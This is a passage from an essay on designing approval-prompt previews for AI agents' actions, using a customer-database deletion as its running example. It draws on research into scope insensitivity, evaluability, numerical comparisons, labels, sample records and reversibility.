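### Pictures of what could go wrong

A picture can also show the consequence itself instead of its size. For *Foresee*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a headset application that guides people through unfamiliar tasks and warns them about mistakes. Someone making a digital painting, for example, might draw the sun on the same layer as the background. This looks fine at first, but moving the sun later will damage the rest of the picture. At such points, a panel shows the question "What if ...?" and an image of the bad outcome.

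In a pilot study with six people, only one of the first four opened the optional panel about mistakes, and only once. For the last two, the panel was always visible, and both said they checked it before acting. Participants generally thought the extra previews could be useful but wanted to get on with the task. The study was tiny, and the interface changed in other ways between participants, but the result is consistent with how people used Chrome's certificate warnings, whose explanation they seldom opened.

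In the main study, 24 people painted a picture, played a video game and mixed a cocktail. Each did one task with basic guidance, one with added videos and one with the full system, which had the videos and pictures of consequences. Across all three tasks, the type of guidance made no significant difference to how well people performed or how much they understood. In painting, people with the full system completed 83% of steps without an error, compared with 47% for those with basic guidance. People with only the videos completed 63%, which was not significantly different from either. The pictures of consequences may have helped, but with eight people in each group, the study can't separate their effect from that of the videos.

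Some participants who saw the image of a bad outcome still couldn't tell what to do differently. One wanted to know exactly which value or selection to change. Others matched the picture in front of them without understanding how that would limit what they could do later. A picture of the customer table after the deletion could have the same problem, because a screen with 50 rows looks much the same whether the table holds 40,000 records or 28,000.

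## Why a larger number may not change the judgement

An employee who understands a figure may still give it too little weight. One reason is scope insensitivity, which means that people's judgements tend to change little when the quantity at stake changes a lot. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about the environment, and economists and psychologists have disagreed about it since the 1980s.

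### The survey about birds

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Exxon expected the US authorities to put a price on the harm to nature, probably using contingent valuation. In this survey method, people state how much they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as the survival of wild birds. Exxon hired researchers to test the method, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes their findings.

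Shoppers in two Atlanta malls received a booklet about migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil, and about a plan to cover the ponds with wire nets. The nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds each year, depending on the booklet. Each booklet also gave that number as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the same migration route. The shoppers then wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets each year through higher prices.

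| Birds saved each year | Share given in the booklet | People | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean by $8, which could easily be chance. The answers varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the smallest and largest programmes runs from about −$21 to +$37. Even an extra $37 would be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many birds.

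Exxon had an obvious interest in this result. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the researchers carried out the studies.

### Judging by a typical image

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) suggest that many readers of the booklet imagined a single exhausted bird, soaked in oil and unable to escape, and that their feeling about that image determined how much they offered to pay. The image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the number has little effect unless something draws attention to it.

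The same thing happens in other judgements. People looking back on a painful medical procedure, for example, largely ignore how long it lasted and judge it by a typical moment. Kahneman and colleagues therefore consider scope insensitivity inevitable in surveys like the one about birds, and doubt that better instructions would remove it.

If this account also applies to approval prompts, the employee will react to how she pictures one record. The agent calls the records "inactive", so she may picture a customer who moved away years ago, and 12,000 of those may seem no worse than 1,200. Changing the description to "customers with open orders" would then affect her more than adding a zero to the count.

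Kahneman and colleagues also describe conditions in which people take size into account. People are more likely to do so when they can easily tell whether a number is high or low, or when they judge a series of cases of different sizes. But they then tend to add the effect of size to their reaction when they should multiply the two. In an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Ritov, people rated the importance of declines in various animal populations. A steeper decline raised the ratings by about the same amount for popular species as for unpopular ones.

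This would be a problem for previews, because a large count should matter a lot if the records belong to customers waiting for goods, and very little if they are duplicates. An employee who adds some concern for a large number, whatever the records are, will become warier in both cases, as with preview A in the first section.

### The case for well-designed surveys

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), Carson accepts that surveys can produce scope insensitivity but attributes it to poor design. Shoppers filling in a form may not pay close attention, and if the description is vague, they have to guess what they would be paying for. People may also doubt that a very large programme would happen. In one survey, respondents valued preserving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because they found the larger plan implausible.

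Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups of people were willing to pay significantly more for a larger good. In one, people offered an average of about $29 to protect a single wilderness area in the Rocky Mountains and $79 to protect all 57. Kahneman and colleagues cite another survey on the same subject in which people offered only 28% more for all 57 areas than for one.

Carson also reanalysed the bird survey without the most extreme answers. Payments then rose significantly with the share of birds saved, from about $48 for the smallest programme to about $65 for the largest. That is still only about a third more for a hundred times as many birds, and Carson concedes that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity to the number saved.

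In a survey about Mono Lake in California, people placed a high value on two successive rises in the water level but a much lower value on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers. Carson takes this as evidence that people pay attention to what a change would do and don't just assume that more is better. An employee may similarly have good reason to care more about 120 open orders than about the other 11,880 records.

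The two sides are partly answering different questions. Carson mainly tests whether people pay any more for a larger good, while Kahneman and colleagues ask whether the increase is large enough to make economic sense. In a large enough sample, a rise from $80 to $88 would pass Carson's test. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, make the same distinction. They found that the vast majority of studies can't be used to tell whether the increase was large enough.

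### How much payments rise

Economists increasingly measure how strongly payment responds to quantity with the scope elasticity, the percentage change in payment divided by the percentage change in quantity. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an elasticity of 0.4, at which a 10% improvement in the environment raises payments by 4%. An elasticity of 0 means quantity has no effect, and 1 means payment rises in proportion to quantity.

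The largest review, *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (Burrows, Newman and colleagues, 2017), examined 111 studies that compared separate groups. In 54% of them, people were not willing to pay significantly more for the larger good. The share was higher after 2001 (59%) than before (49%), although survey methods had supposedly improved. Only 21 studies allowed a proper estimate of the elasticity of willingness to pay with respect to the size of the good. It was below 0.2 in 12 of these and above 0.5 in three.

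Some individual studies find a stronger response to size. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked separate groups of Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an oil spill of one of four sizes. The average rose from 1,086 kroner a year for the smallest spill to 1,869 for the largest, an elasticity of 0.27. The elasticity was 0.41 after they accounted for how likely people thought each spill was. Dugstad and colleagues found elasticities between 0.13 and 0.58 in a study of renewable energy. Lopes and Kipperberg also cite an analysis of earlier surveys in which people responded more to size when the survey stated the change as an absolute number, which is a reason to give counts in previews.

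In *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, Chung (2025) tested whether a more vivid presentation helps. People watched a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon, either on a tablet or through a virtual reality headset in a warm, humid room that smelled of wet soil. They then said how much they would pay to protect 20% and 50% of the forest. The elasticity was about 0.58 in both groups, so the more vivid version made no real difference. But each person put a value on both levels of protection, which makes it much easier to take size into account than in the bird survey.

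A low elasticity can be reasonable. Someone may value the first 2,000 birds more than the next 2,000, and economic theory allows any elasticity between 0 and 1. Burrows and colleagues suggest 0.2 as a minimum, but Dugstad and colleagues reject fixed cutoffs. Harm may also grow more slowly than the count. If restoring a backup takes an hour whether it contains 1,200 records or 12,000, deleting 12,000 records isn't ten times as bad as deleting 1,200.

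### Diminishing sensitivity

Diminishing sensitivity means that each additional record adds less concern than the one before. A simple formula for this is:

concern = k × N^a

Here N is the number of records, k is the concern about a single record, and the exponent a is the elasticity. If a is 1, a thousand times as many records cause a thousand times as much concern. If a is 0.3, they cause only about eight times as much, because 1,000^0.3 ≈ 7.9. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured it for approval prompts. The table shows how much depends on it:

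| Exponent a | Example | Ten times as many | A thousand times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Bird survey | 1.05 times the concern | 1.15 times |
| 0.22 | Survey on drinking-water risk | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.3 | Illustration | 2 times | 7.9 times |
| 0.58 | Amazon survey | 3.8 times | 55 times |
| 1 | Proportional response | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Kahneman and colleagues cite the drinking-water survey as a case of relatively high sensitivity. In it, a 600-fold increase in the risk raised payments about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

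If people's reactions to previews follow this formula, a larger number will always cause more concern, but the increase will be small unless the number is many times larger. With an exponent of 0.3, the employee would be only 7% more concerned about 15,000 records than about 12,000.

A low exponent matters because her concern depends on her mood, her workload and the wording of the prompt as well as the number of records. If it depended only on the number, she could refuse every deletion above 5,000 records as reliably with an exponent of 0.3 as with an exponent of 1, since she only has to approve or refuse. Suppose that the other factors typically double or halve her concern (a standard deviation of a factor of two). With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many records also doubles her concern, so d' between deletions of 1,200 and 12,000 records is about 1. With the exponent from the bird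 survey, d' is about 0.07, and she can hardly tell the two deletions apart.

### A number with nothing to compare it to

Another explanation is that people often don't know whether a number is large. Hsee (1996) asked people to imagine that they were shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw only one of the dictionaries, and others saw both. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, reports how much they were willing to pay on average:

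| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. So when people saw only one dictionary, the cover counted for more than the entries. When they saw both side by side, they could easily tell that one had twice as many entries as the other. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that people judging something alone rely on the features that are easy to evaluate, which may not be the important ones.

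Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein call judging options alone "separate evaluation" and judging them side by side "joint evaluation", and review many studies in which people's preferences changed between the two. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a replication with 403 people. The replication confirmed that people who judge options alone can value the smaller one more, though the size of the effect varied between scenarios.

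Approval prompts normally appear one at a time, so people judge them in the situation where quantity has the least influence. The employee may not know whether 12,000 is a lot of inactive customers for a company like hers. An open order is easier to evaluate, because she knows that somebody is waiting for goods. She might worry more about a deletion of 500 records, 5 of them with open orders, than about a deletion of 12,000 with no such obvious flaw. If the main problem is that the number is hard to evaluate, giving her a standard to compare it with should increase its influence on her judgement.

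Designers can easily miss this problem because a team that puts two mock-ups on the same screen, one with 1,200 records and one with 12,000, will see the difference at once. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, part of a database of replications, describes an experiment in which people imagined selling different numbers of books. People who compared the numbers side by side expected a larger difference in happiness than was found among people who considered only one number. The team should therefore test each mock-up on people who haven't seen the other.

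### Numbed feelings and very large numbers

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people respond to suffering mainly through their feelings, which weaken as the number of victims grows. In a 1997 experiment by Slovic and colleagues, people thought saving 4,500 lives was less worthwhile in a refugee camp of 250,000 than in one of 11,000. Slovic has since suggested that compassion may decline rather than just level off, which relates to the finding that people often give more to help one named victim than to help many.

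If numbing affects how people respond to previews, a standard of comparison won't be enough. The employee could know that 12,000 is ten times the usual number and still feel nothing. She might even care less about 12,000 customers than about one whose name she recognises. But deleting a customer record is a much smaller harm than a death, and she may not feel strongly about even one deletion. Numbing is probably more relevant to an agent that allocates medical appointments or cuts off people's electricity.

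People also have trouble with very large numbers. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked adults to mark numbers on a line from one thousand to one billion. One million belongs almost at the left end, since it is a thousandth of a billion. About half of the participants placed numbers roughly correctly, but nearly all the others put one million about halfway along, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were evenly spaced.

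This explanation predicts that people will make mistakes when an agent deletes log entries or files by the million, but will have no particular difficulty with 12,000 of 40,000 customers. Someone who thinks of a billion as just the next step up from a million may not realise that 2 billion log entries is a thousand times as many as 2 million. Writing the two numbers as "2,000 million" and "2 million" might help, because the unit stays the same.

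Researchers could separate some of these explanations by showing each participant one preview, with either a small or a large count, and telling only half the participants how many records a normal clean-up removes. If the count affects the judgement only of participants who know the normal number, the main problem is evaluability. If a much larger count has little effect even on those participants, diminishing sensitivity or numbing is more likely.

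### Checking the number against the instruction

An approver's task differs from that of the shoppers in Atlanta, who had to express a feeling about birds in dollars, with no correct answer and no experience of buying such a thing. When Desvousges and colleagues tested early versions of their surveys, many people tried to guess what the programme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them. The cost of covering a pond may have little to do with how many birds die in it. Others may have been paying for the satisfaction of helping, which economists call a warm glow. A small good cause can provide that as well as a large one. An employee who approves a deletion isn't giving to charity, so these reasons for ignoring the number don't apply to her.

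She also usually knows what she asked for, which gives her a standard of comparison that the dictionary buyers lacked. If she told the agent to delete 50 test accounts and the preview shows 12,000, she only has to notice that the numbers don't match. She doesn't need to know whether 12,000 is a lot for a database, or to feel 240 times as concerned.

How well this mismatch check works depends on the instruction:

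| Instruction | Number she might expect | What 12,000 would tell her |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete the 50 test accounts" | 50 | Something has clearly gone wrong |
| "Delete customers who closed their accounts last year" | Perhaps 4,000 | The number is three times too high, or her guess was wrong |
| "Tidy the customer database" | No clear idea | Very little |

People often give agents vague instructions like the last one, because working out the details is the agent's job. The employee then has to judge the number on its own, so the research on scope insensitivity applies again. Even if she could have made a rough guess beforehand, the preview may show her 12,000 before she has thought about it, and that figure may seem about right simply because it is the first one she has seen.

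The software can simply ask the user for the expected number before the agent starts. If she enters "about 50", it can compare that with the count and stop the deletion without relying on her to notice the difference. It could also highlight the mismatch in the prompt, which would help if she has stopped reading previews closely. When the instruction is vague, even a rough limit such as "fewer than 1,000" would catch a deletion of 12,000.

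A matching number doesn't prove that the agent has chosen the right records. If it were about to delete 50 real customers instead of 50 test accounts, the preview would still show the number the user expected. To catch that mistake, she needs to know what the records are, for example that some have open orders.

She also can't use the check to judge whether a deletion she did ask for is wise. Suppose she expects to remove 12,000 old customer records and has to decide whether a tidier database is worth the risk of losing something important. Like the shoppers, she must weigh a large number against a benefit that is hard to measure, and she may make the same decision for 1,200 records as for 12,000.

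Most people have a good idea of what £12,000 is worth because they know what they earn and what things cost, so they probably have a better standard for judging a preview of a payment than a preview of a deletion. Experience can also give people a standard for records. An employee who approves clean-ups every week learns that they usually remove a few hundred records, much as people in the experiments paid more attention to size when it varied from case to case. But the same routine makes her less likely to read the preview, while someone who uses the agent twice a year may read it carefully without knowing what number to expect.

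## Comparisons and concrete examples

Occasional users lack a standard for judging the number in a preview. The preview can provide one by comparing the number with something familiar, attaching a label such as "unusually large", or showing some of the records themselves.

### Comparisons with something familiar

Perspective sentences restate an unfamiliar number in terms readers already understand. Hollingworth, in *BE Bites*, introduces research on them with a sentence from the New York Times: "Americans own almost 300 million firearms." The figure means more to most readers once they learn that it is about one per person.

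Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, asked online workers to write sentences that put numbers in context using ratios, ranks and changes of unit. In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people, these sentences helped readers remember numbers they had read, estimate numbers they hadn't read, and spot numbers the researchers had altered. Hullman, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-Expression Strategies*, put the gains in recall and estimation at roughly 10 to 15%.

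Spotting altered numbers is the most similar of these tasks to an approver's job. A reader could easily miss an extra zero in "3 billion firearms", but the same number expressed as "about nine firearms per person" looks wrong immediately.

The benefits can also last. In experiments with over 1,000 people on what makes a comparison work, Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018, *To Put That in Perspective*) still found better comprehension six weeks later. An employee decides within seconds, so she doesn't need to remember the comparison for that long, but remembering the usual size of a clean-up can help her judge the next preview.

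Some kinds of comparison work better than others. Hullman and colleagues built software that compares weights, lengths and volumes with those of everyday objects. They asked 120 people to estimate measurements, such as the weight of a grand piano, by moving a slider. Without help, people were off by 35% on average. When the software showed objects of similar size beside their guess, the error fell to 28.5%. When it expressed the guess as a multiple of one object, such as 2.3 laptops, the error was 34.7%, almost the same as without help. Hullman and colleagues suspect that the multiples took too much effort to interpret because they changed every time the slider moved.

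In a separate test with news articles, people rated both kinds of comparison about two points more helpful, on a seven-point scale, than no comparison, so their ratings didn't reflect the difference in accuracy.

Hullman and colleagues recommend objects that are familiar, vary little in size and are close to the number in question. A park bench is a good comparison for 55 inches, and 46 crayons laid end to end are a bad one. A small football stadium meets all these conditions for 12,000 people, but knowing how many seats it has doesn't help anyone judge a deletion. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues also point out in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (2023) that the most helpful comparison can depend on the number's context.

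For the customer database, the software could choose among several true comparisons:

| Comparison | What the employee could learn from it |
|---|---|
| 12,000 people would fill a small football stadium | Very little |
| Clean-ups of this database usually delete about 300 records | The agent's rule may be too broad |
| The company gained 12,000 customers in the past three years | How long it took to build up this many records |
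| The largest clean-up so far deleted 14,000 records | A deletion of this size has happened before |

The usual size is probably the most useful comparison, because it relates directly to the mistake she is looking for. The last comparison could reassure her for no good reason, for example if the company deleted those 14,000 records after merging two databases. The slider experiment suggests writing "usually about 300" rather than "40 times the usual number", though a fixed multiple may be easier to use than one that keeps changing.

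A comparison doesn't have to be exact to be helpful. In *Putting scientific results in perspective*, Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) explained the size of a treatment's effect to laypeople, in some versions by comparing it with a familiar difference, such as the height difference between people of different ages. These analogies could be as helpful as more precise statistical statements.

To show the usual size of a clean-up, the software needs a record of earlier ones of the same kind, because a yearly purge will look alarming next to a weekly one. If the agent's last ten clean-ups were all too broad, another that is too broad will look normal. If there has never been a clean-up, the preview should show that instead of using a figure from another database.

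### Labels such as "unusually large"

With a label, the employee doesn't have to compare the two numbers. Ellen Peters and colleagues tested labels in four experiments, published in 2009, in which people judged hypothetical hospitals from figures such as ratings of the quality of care. Some people also saw a label beside each figure, such as "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". The labels led people to give the quality of care more weight, and led less numerate people to rely less on their current mood.

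A label could therefore make it easier to tell a large deletion from a small one, by making the number matter more and the employee's mood matter less.

The danger is that she will go by the label and stop thinking about the number. In an experiment that Brian Zikmund-Fisher and others published in 2007, women imagined receiving prenatal screening results. The same numerical risk worried them more, and made them more interested in further testing, when it came with a label such as "abnormal". The label gave them no new information about the risk except that it was above a cutoff somebody had chosen.

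In a preview, that line may be in the wrong place or may concern the wrong thing. Suppose that the software labels a clean-up "unusually large" if it deletes more records than 95% of earlier ones did:

| Proposal | Label | Records with open orders |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 12,000 old records | Unusually large | 120 |
| Delete 12,000 duplicates | Unusually large | 0 |
| Delete 280 records | Normal size | 280 |

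The label is correct in all three rows, but an employee who relied on it would refuse the harmless deletion of duplicates and approve the third proposal, the worst of the three. The word "normal" is the main problem, because she could easily take it to mean that somebody has checked the deletion and found it safe. The software should therefore leave ordinary sizes unlabelled.

The preview should also describe only what the software has measured. The employee can check "unusually large" if the preview also gives the usual number, but she can't check "high risk" without knowing how the software defines risk. GuardedAct, which converts its blast radius into "low", "medium" or "high", has this problem if operators see only the label.

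A cutoff at 95% also means that about one harmless clean-up in 20 will carry the label. An employee who sees it every few days will probably stop noticing it, so a company with many clean-ups may need a higher cutoff.

### Showing people their own data

Software can show some of the things a number refers to instead of describing the number. Harbach (2014) tested this in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, using the screen that lists an Android app's permissions before installation. The standard screen described the permissions in general terms, while the new one showed randomly chosen examples of what the app could reach, such as three contacts, three recent calls and photos from the phone, which changed every 1.5 seconds.

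In the laboratory, 36 people used a copy of Google's app store on their own phones. For each of six purposes, they could install one of two suitable apps, one of which requested more permissions, or neither. Half of them saw the new screen and looked at it for a median of 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for the standard screen. In all six cases, more people installed neither app when they saw the new screen than when they saw the standard one.

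Harbach then repeated the test online with 332 people, who chose apps for a fictional friend called John. The table shows the share of people who made each choice, first with the standard screen and then with the examples:

| Type of app | App with more permissions | App with fewer permissions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | 50% → 29% | 36% → 34% | 14% → 38% |
| Notes | 13% → 13% | 79% → 58% | 8% → 29% |
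| Puzzle game | 45% → 23% | 49% → 68% | 6% → 9% |
| Weather | 18% → 15% | 76% → 71% | 6% → 14% |
| Photo editing | 71% → 49% | 20% → 28% | 9% → 23% |
| Search | 83% → 65% | 16% → 21% | 1% → 15% |
| Average | 47% → 32% | 46% → 46% | 7% → 21% |

On average, the examples made people less likely to install the apps with more permissions and no less likely to install those with fewer. This looks like the effect of preview B in the first section, which helped people tell harmful proposals from harmless ones. But some people who gave up an app with more permissions will have switched to one with fewer, and this may hide a drop in installs among people who simply became warier. The notes apps suggest that this happened, because the install rate fell by 21 percentage points for the one with two permissions and did not fall for the one with eight.

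The examples also made more people very afraid that John would lose personal data. When asked how afraid of this the screen had made them, 33% of those who saw the examples chose the highest rating, compared with 8% of those who saw the standard screen. Whichever screen they saw, people who chose that rating looked at it for about five seconds longer than the others. Harbach thinks the fear made them pay attention, though reading more carefully may also have made people more afraid.

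The new screen also had clearer wording and slightly larger headings, so the examples may not explain the whole effect. In the online test, the photos and contacts weren't the participants' own. Harbach also mentions an experiment by Egelman in which a Facebook login dialog showed people details from their own profiles. Most people ignored its contents because of habituation, so personal examples don't always hold attention. However, people had already shared these details with Facebook, unlike the photos and contacts on a phone.

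Everyone in these tests was seeing the new screen for the first time. Random examples change with every installation, which might slow habituation, but Harbach did not test this over a longer period. Extreme examples may also lose their effect, because an app that can delete photos will rarely do so, and people may stop believing a screen that keeps warning them about it. Approval prompts have less of this problem, because the agent will delete the records the preview shows.

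### Notices about audiences and data sharing

Some privacy notices come closer to an impact preview because they combine a count with a few examples. Many people post on Facebook without thinking about who will see their posts. One man regretted posting party photos after realising that his profile was public. In *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, Wang, Leon and colleagues added visual reminders of a post's audience and a delay before publication. In a three-week trial with 21 users, these changes had no statistically significant effect on what people posted. Wang and colleagues concluded from the logs and a final survey that the changes had helped some participants but not others.

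A later six-week trial had 28 users. Reminders about the audience prevented some unintended disclosures without much burden, though some users thought them unnecessary or intrusive. Users found the delay both useful and annoying. Both trials had too few users to measure a small effect reliably.

Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, studied notices with much larger numbers. They followed 23 Android users for 22 days. In the first week, they only recorded how apps used each person's data. In the second, they gave participants a permission manager, a tool for restricting what apps could access. For the last eight days, participants also received one notice a day about their location, contacts, calendar or call log. Each notice stated how many times apps had accessed that data, how many apps had done so, and the names of three of them, chosen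 at random.

With the permission manager alone, 15 people restricted 272 permissions, but interest dropped sharply after the first few days. After the notices began, 16 people restricted another 122 permissions, 78% of them in direct response to a notice. Eleven of the 16 had already restricted some permissions the week before. The notices probably caused most of the new restrictions, since interest had been falling, but the study had no comparison group that kept the permission manager without the notices.

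Still, only 17 of the 125 notices people received (14%) led to a restriction within ten minutes. People opened the permission manager after 42% of the notices, chose to keep sharing after 25% and ignored 33%. One participant dismissed a notice without reading it when it covered the running app during a run.

The response also weakened quickly. Each participant was due to receive a second notice about the same type of data four days after the first:

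| Response | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the permission manager | 23 | 11 |
| Chose to keep sharing | 5 | 12 |
| Ignored it | 13 | 18 |

Almuhimedi and colleagues think that people's preferences had not changed in four days, so they had little left to do. The second notice also covered only four days instead of 14 to 18, so its number was usually smaller. The study ended after eight days of notices, and nobody knows whether the notices would have kept working for months.

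The count seems to have mattered. People were more likely to open the permission manager when the number of accesses was higher, and all eight interviewees said the number caught their attention. But one who was shocked by 4,182 accesses and another who called 356 "huge" had no idea how often an app normally checks a phone's location. A large number can attract attention without helping people judge whether it is too large, so a preview should also give the usual number.

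Naming randomly chosen apps had a moderate effect. The 17 notices that led to restrictions named 48 apps, and people restricted 11 of them. Other participants wanted to see the full list first. One opened it, found that a weather app had checked the phone's location thousands of times, and later removed the app.

Examples may need to appear beside the buttons. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an experiment by Adjerid and others in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the decision cancelled the notice's effect.

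### The case for one vivid example

People tend to do more for one identified person than for a larger group they know only through statistics, which is called the identifiable victim effect. A designer might conclude from this that a single named customer would move the employee more than any number. In an experiment that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007, students could donate part of the five dollars they had just earned to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

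If the same happened with previews, one customer's story would cause more concern than "120 open orders", and adding the number to the story would reduce that concern. But the effect may be much smaller, or absent. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found practically no difference between the effects of the girl's story and the statistics.

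The failed replication weakens the argument for choosing one customer to stir the employee's feelings. It also removes a reason to leave out the number, since there is little evidence that the number would reduce the effect. Even if the effect were strong, the story would make the employee warier of harmless deletions as well as harmful ones, because a sympathetic customer can be found in almost any deletion.

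Experiments with much more elaborate stories support this caution. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own life with the help of an AI system that knew their circumstances. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily life. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

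| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk felt closer, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk felt closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

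The stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but they changed people's views on science funding much less than their views on satellites. The two experiments measured those views differently, which may explain part of the gap. In the first experiment, people who already knew the subject hardly changed their views. An employee who handles customer records every day may likewise find a story about a disappointed customer vivid without changing her decision. She also won't spend six minutes writing the story, as the participants did.

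The better reason to show examples is the information they contain. If the agent calls the records inactive but one belongs to a customer who ordered last week, the employee can see that the description is wrong, whatever she feels about the customer.

### Which records to show

The simplest method is to pick three of the 12,000 records at random. Since 120 of them have open orders, each pick has a 1% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one of n random records belongs to a group that makes up a share p of the total is:

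1 − (1 − p)^n

For three records, the chance of including an open order is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The other 97% of the time, the employee would see three customers who really are inactive, and she would probably feel more confident than if she had seen no examples. The software would have to show 69 records for a 50% chance of including an open order and about 300 for a 95% chance.

Random samples work better for mistakes that affect many records:

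| Share of records that the agent should keep | Chance that 3 random records include one | Chance that 10 do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% | More than 99% |

A small random sample can therefore reveal that the agent has chosen the wrong table or reversed its rule, but not that it has included a few important customers by accident. To find those, the software should choose examples starting with the records whose loss would do the most harm. Harbach makes a similar suggestion about photos, since a picture of somebody's child will probably have more effect than a random landscape.

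With the usual size and three records chosen in this way, the preview might read:

> This action will delete 12,000 of 40,000 customer records (30%). Clean-ups of this database usually delete about 300. 120 of the records to be deleted have open orders. The three largest orders, all placed by phone, are from Dunmore Joinery (£4,200, 24 November), Castle Street Dental Practice (£2,950, 30 November) and Harcourt Primary School (£1,780, 1 December). For seven days, you can restore the deleted records from last night's backup.

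The employee can tell from the number 120 that something is wrong, and from the examples she can guess why. All three customers ordered by phone, so the "last activity" date the agent used probably covers only website visits. She can now ask for a better rule instead of just refusing the deletion.

The preview has to show how the software chose the examples. If it showed three large orders without the number 120, she might think most of the 12,000 customers are waiting for goods. The agent's model should also not choose the examples. If it has misinterpreted "last activity", it will probably pick customers who look inactive under the same misinterpretation.

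Choosing records by consequence works only for harms that somebody has thought of. The software can look for open orders and unpaid invoices, but it won't find a customer whose records the company must keep for a lawsuit if this appears only in the lawyers' emails. Showing one or two random records would give the employee a small chance of noticing such a case. Records that barely meet the agent's rule are also worth showing. If customers last active in November 2024, right before the cutoff, have clearly left, those inactive for longer probably have too.

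Real examples can expose private information to the person approving the action or anyone else who can see the screen. Harbach suggests letting people hide such details until they press a button. For the customer database, the software could replace the names with order numbers, which still show that the orders exist.

If the agent instead proposed to delete 12,000 duplicates, the same search would find no open orders that depend on them. The preview could show three of the duplicates beside the records that would remain, so the employee could check that they are copies.

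## Showing whether an action can be undone

The preview for the customer database shows that the employee would have seven days to restore the deleted records from last night's backup. That line can matter more than the 12,000 figure, because deleting the wrong records does much less harm if she can get them back. But "can be undone" can describe several different situations, and in some of them she would still lose a lot.

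### Steps, deadlines, stages and traces

In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025) worked with 12 experts on a taxonomy of the effects an AI agent can have when it operates a phone. They began with three levels of reversibility: reversible in one step, reversible in several steps, and impossible to reverse without outside help. The experts found this too simple, and the final taxonomy has five types. The right-hand column below lists possible additions to a preview for each type.

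| Type | Example | Useful detail in a preview |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly reversible | Switching dark mode on or off | None |
| Several steps | Restoring a deleted account after confirming ownership | What the steps are |
| Several steps within a time limit | Retracting a message within two minutes | The deadline |
| Depends on the stage | Cancelling an order before it ships, or returning it afterwards | What makes undoing harder, and when |
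| Impossible without outside help | Asking customer service to restore a deleted account | Whom to ask |

The clean-up has a time limit of seven days. A limit that depends on an event is harder to show, because somebody else may control when the event happens. If an agent orders 500 office chairs, the buyer can cancel for free until the supplier ships them, which may be tomorrow or in an hour. The preview can show that free cancellation ends at shipping, but often can't show when that will be.

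Zhang and colleagues treat the traces left after an action is undone as a separate category. Undoing a formatting change restores the document exactly, but reverting an edit in a shared document leaves the edit in its history, and cancelling an order may trigger a confirmation email. In the clean-up, the database might send every deleted customer a goodbye email. Even if the employee restored all 12,000 records the same afternoon, the customers would still have read that the company had closed their accounts.

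### Restoring and compensating

Restoring a state means putting things back as they were, such as by recovering a deleted file. Compensating means doing something else to make up for the harm. For example, a person who has sent an offensive message can only apologize.

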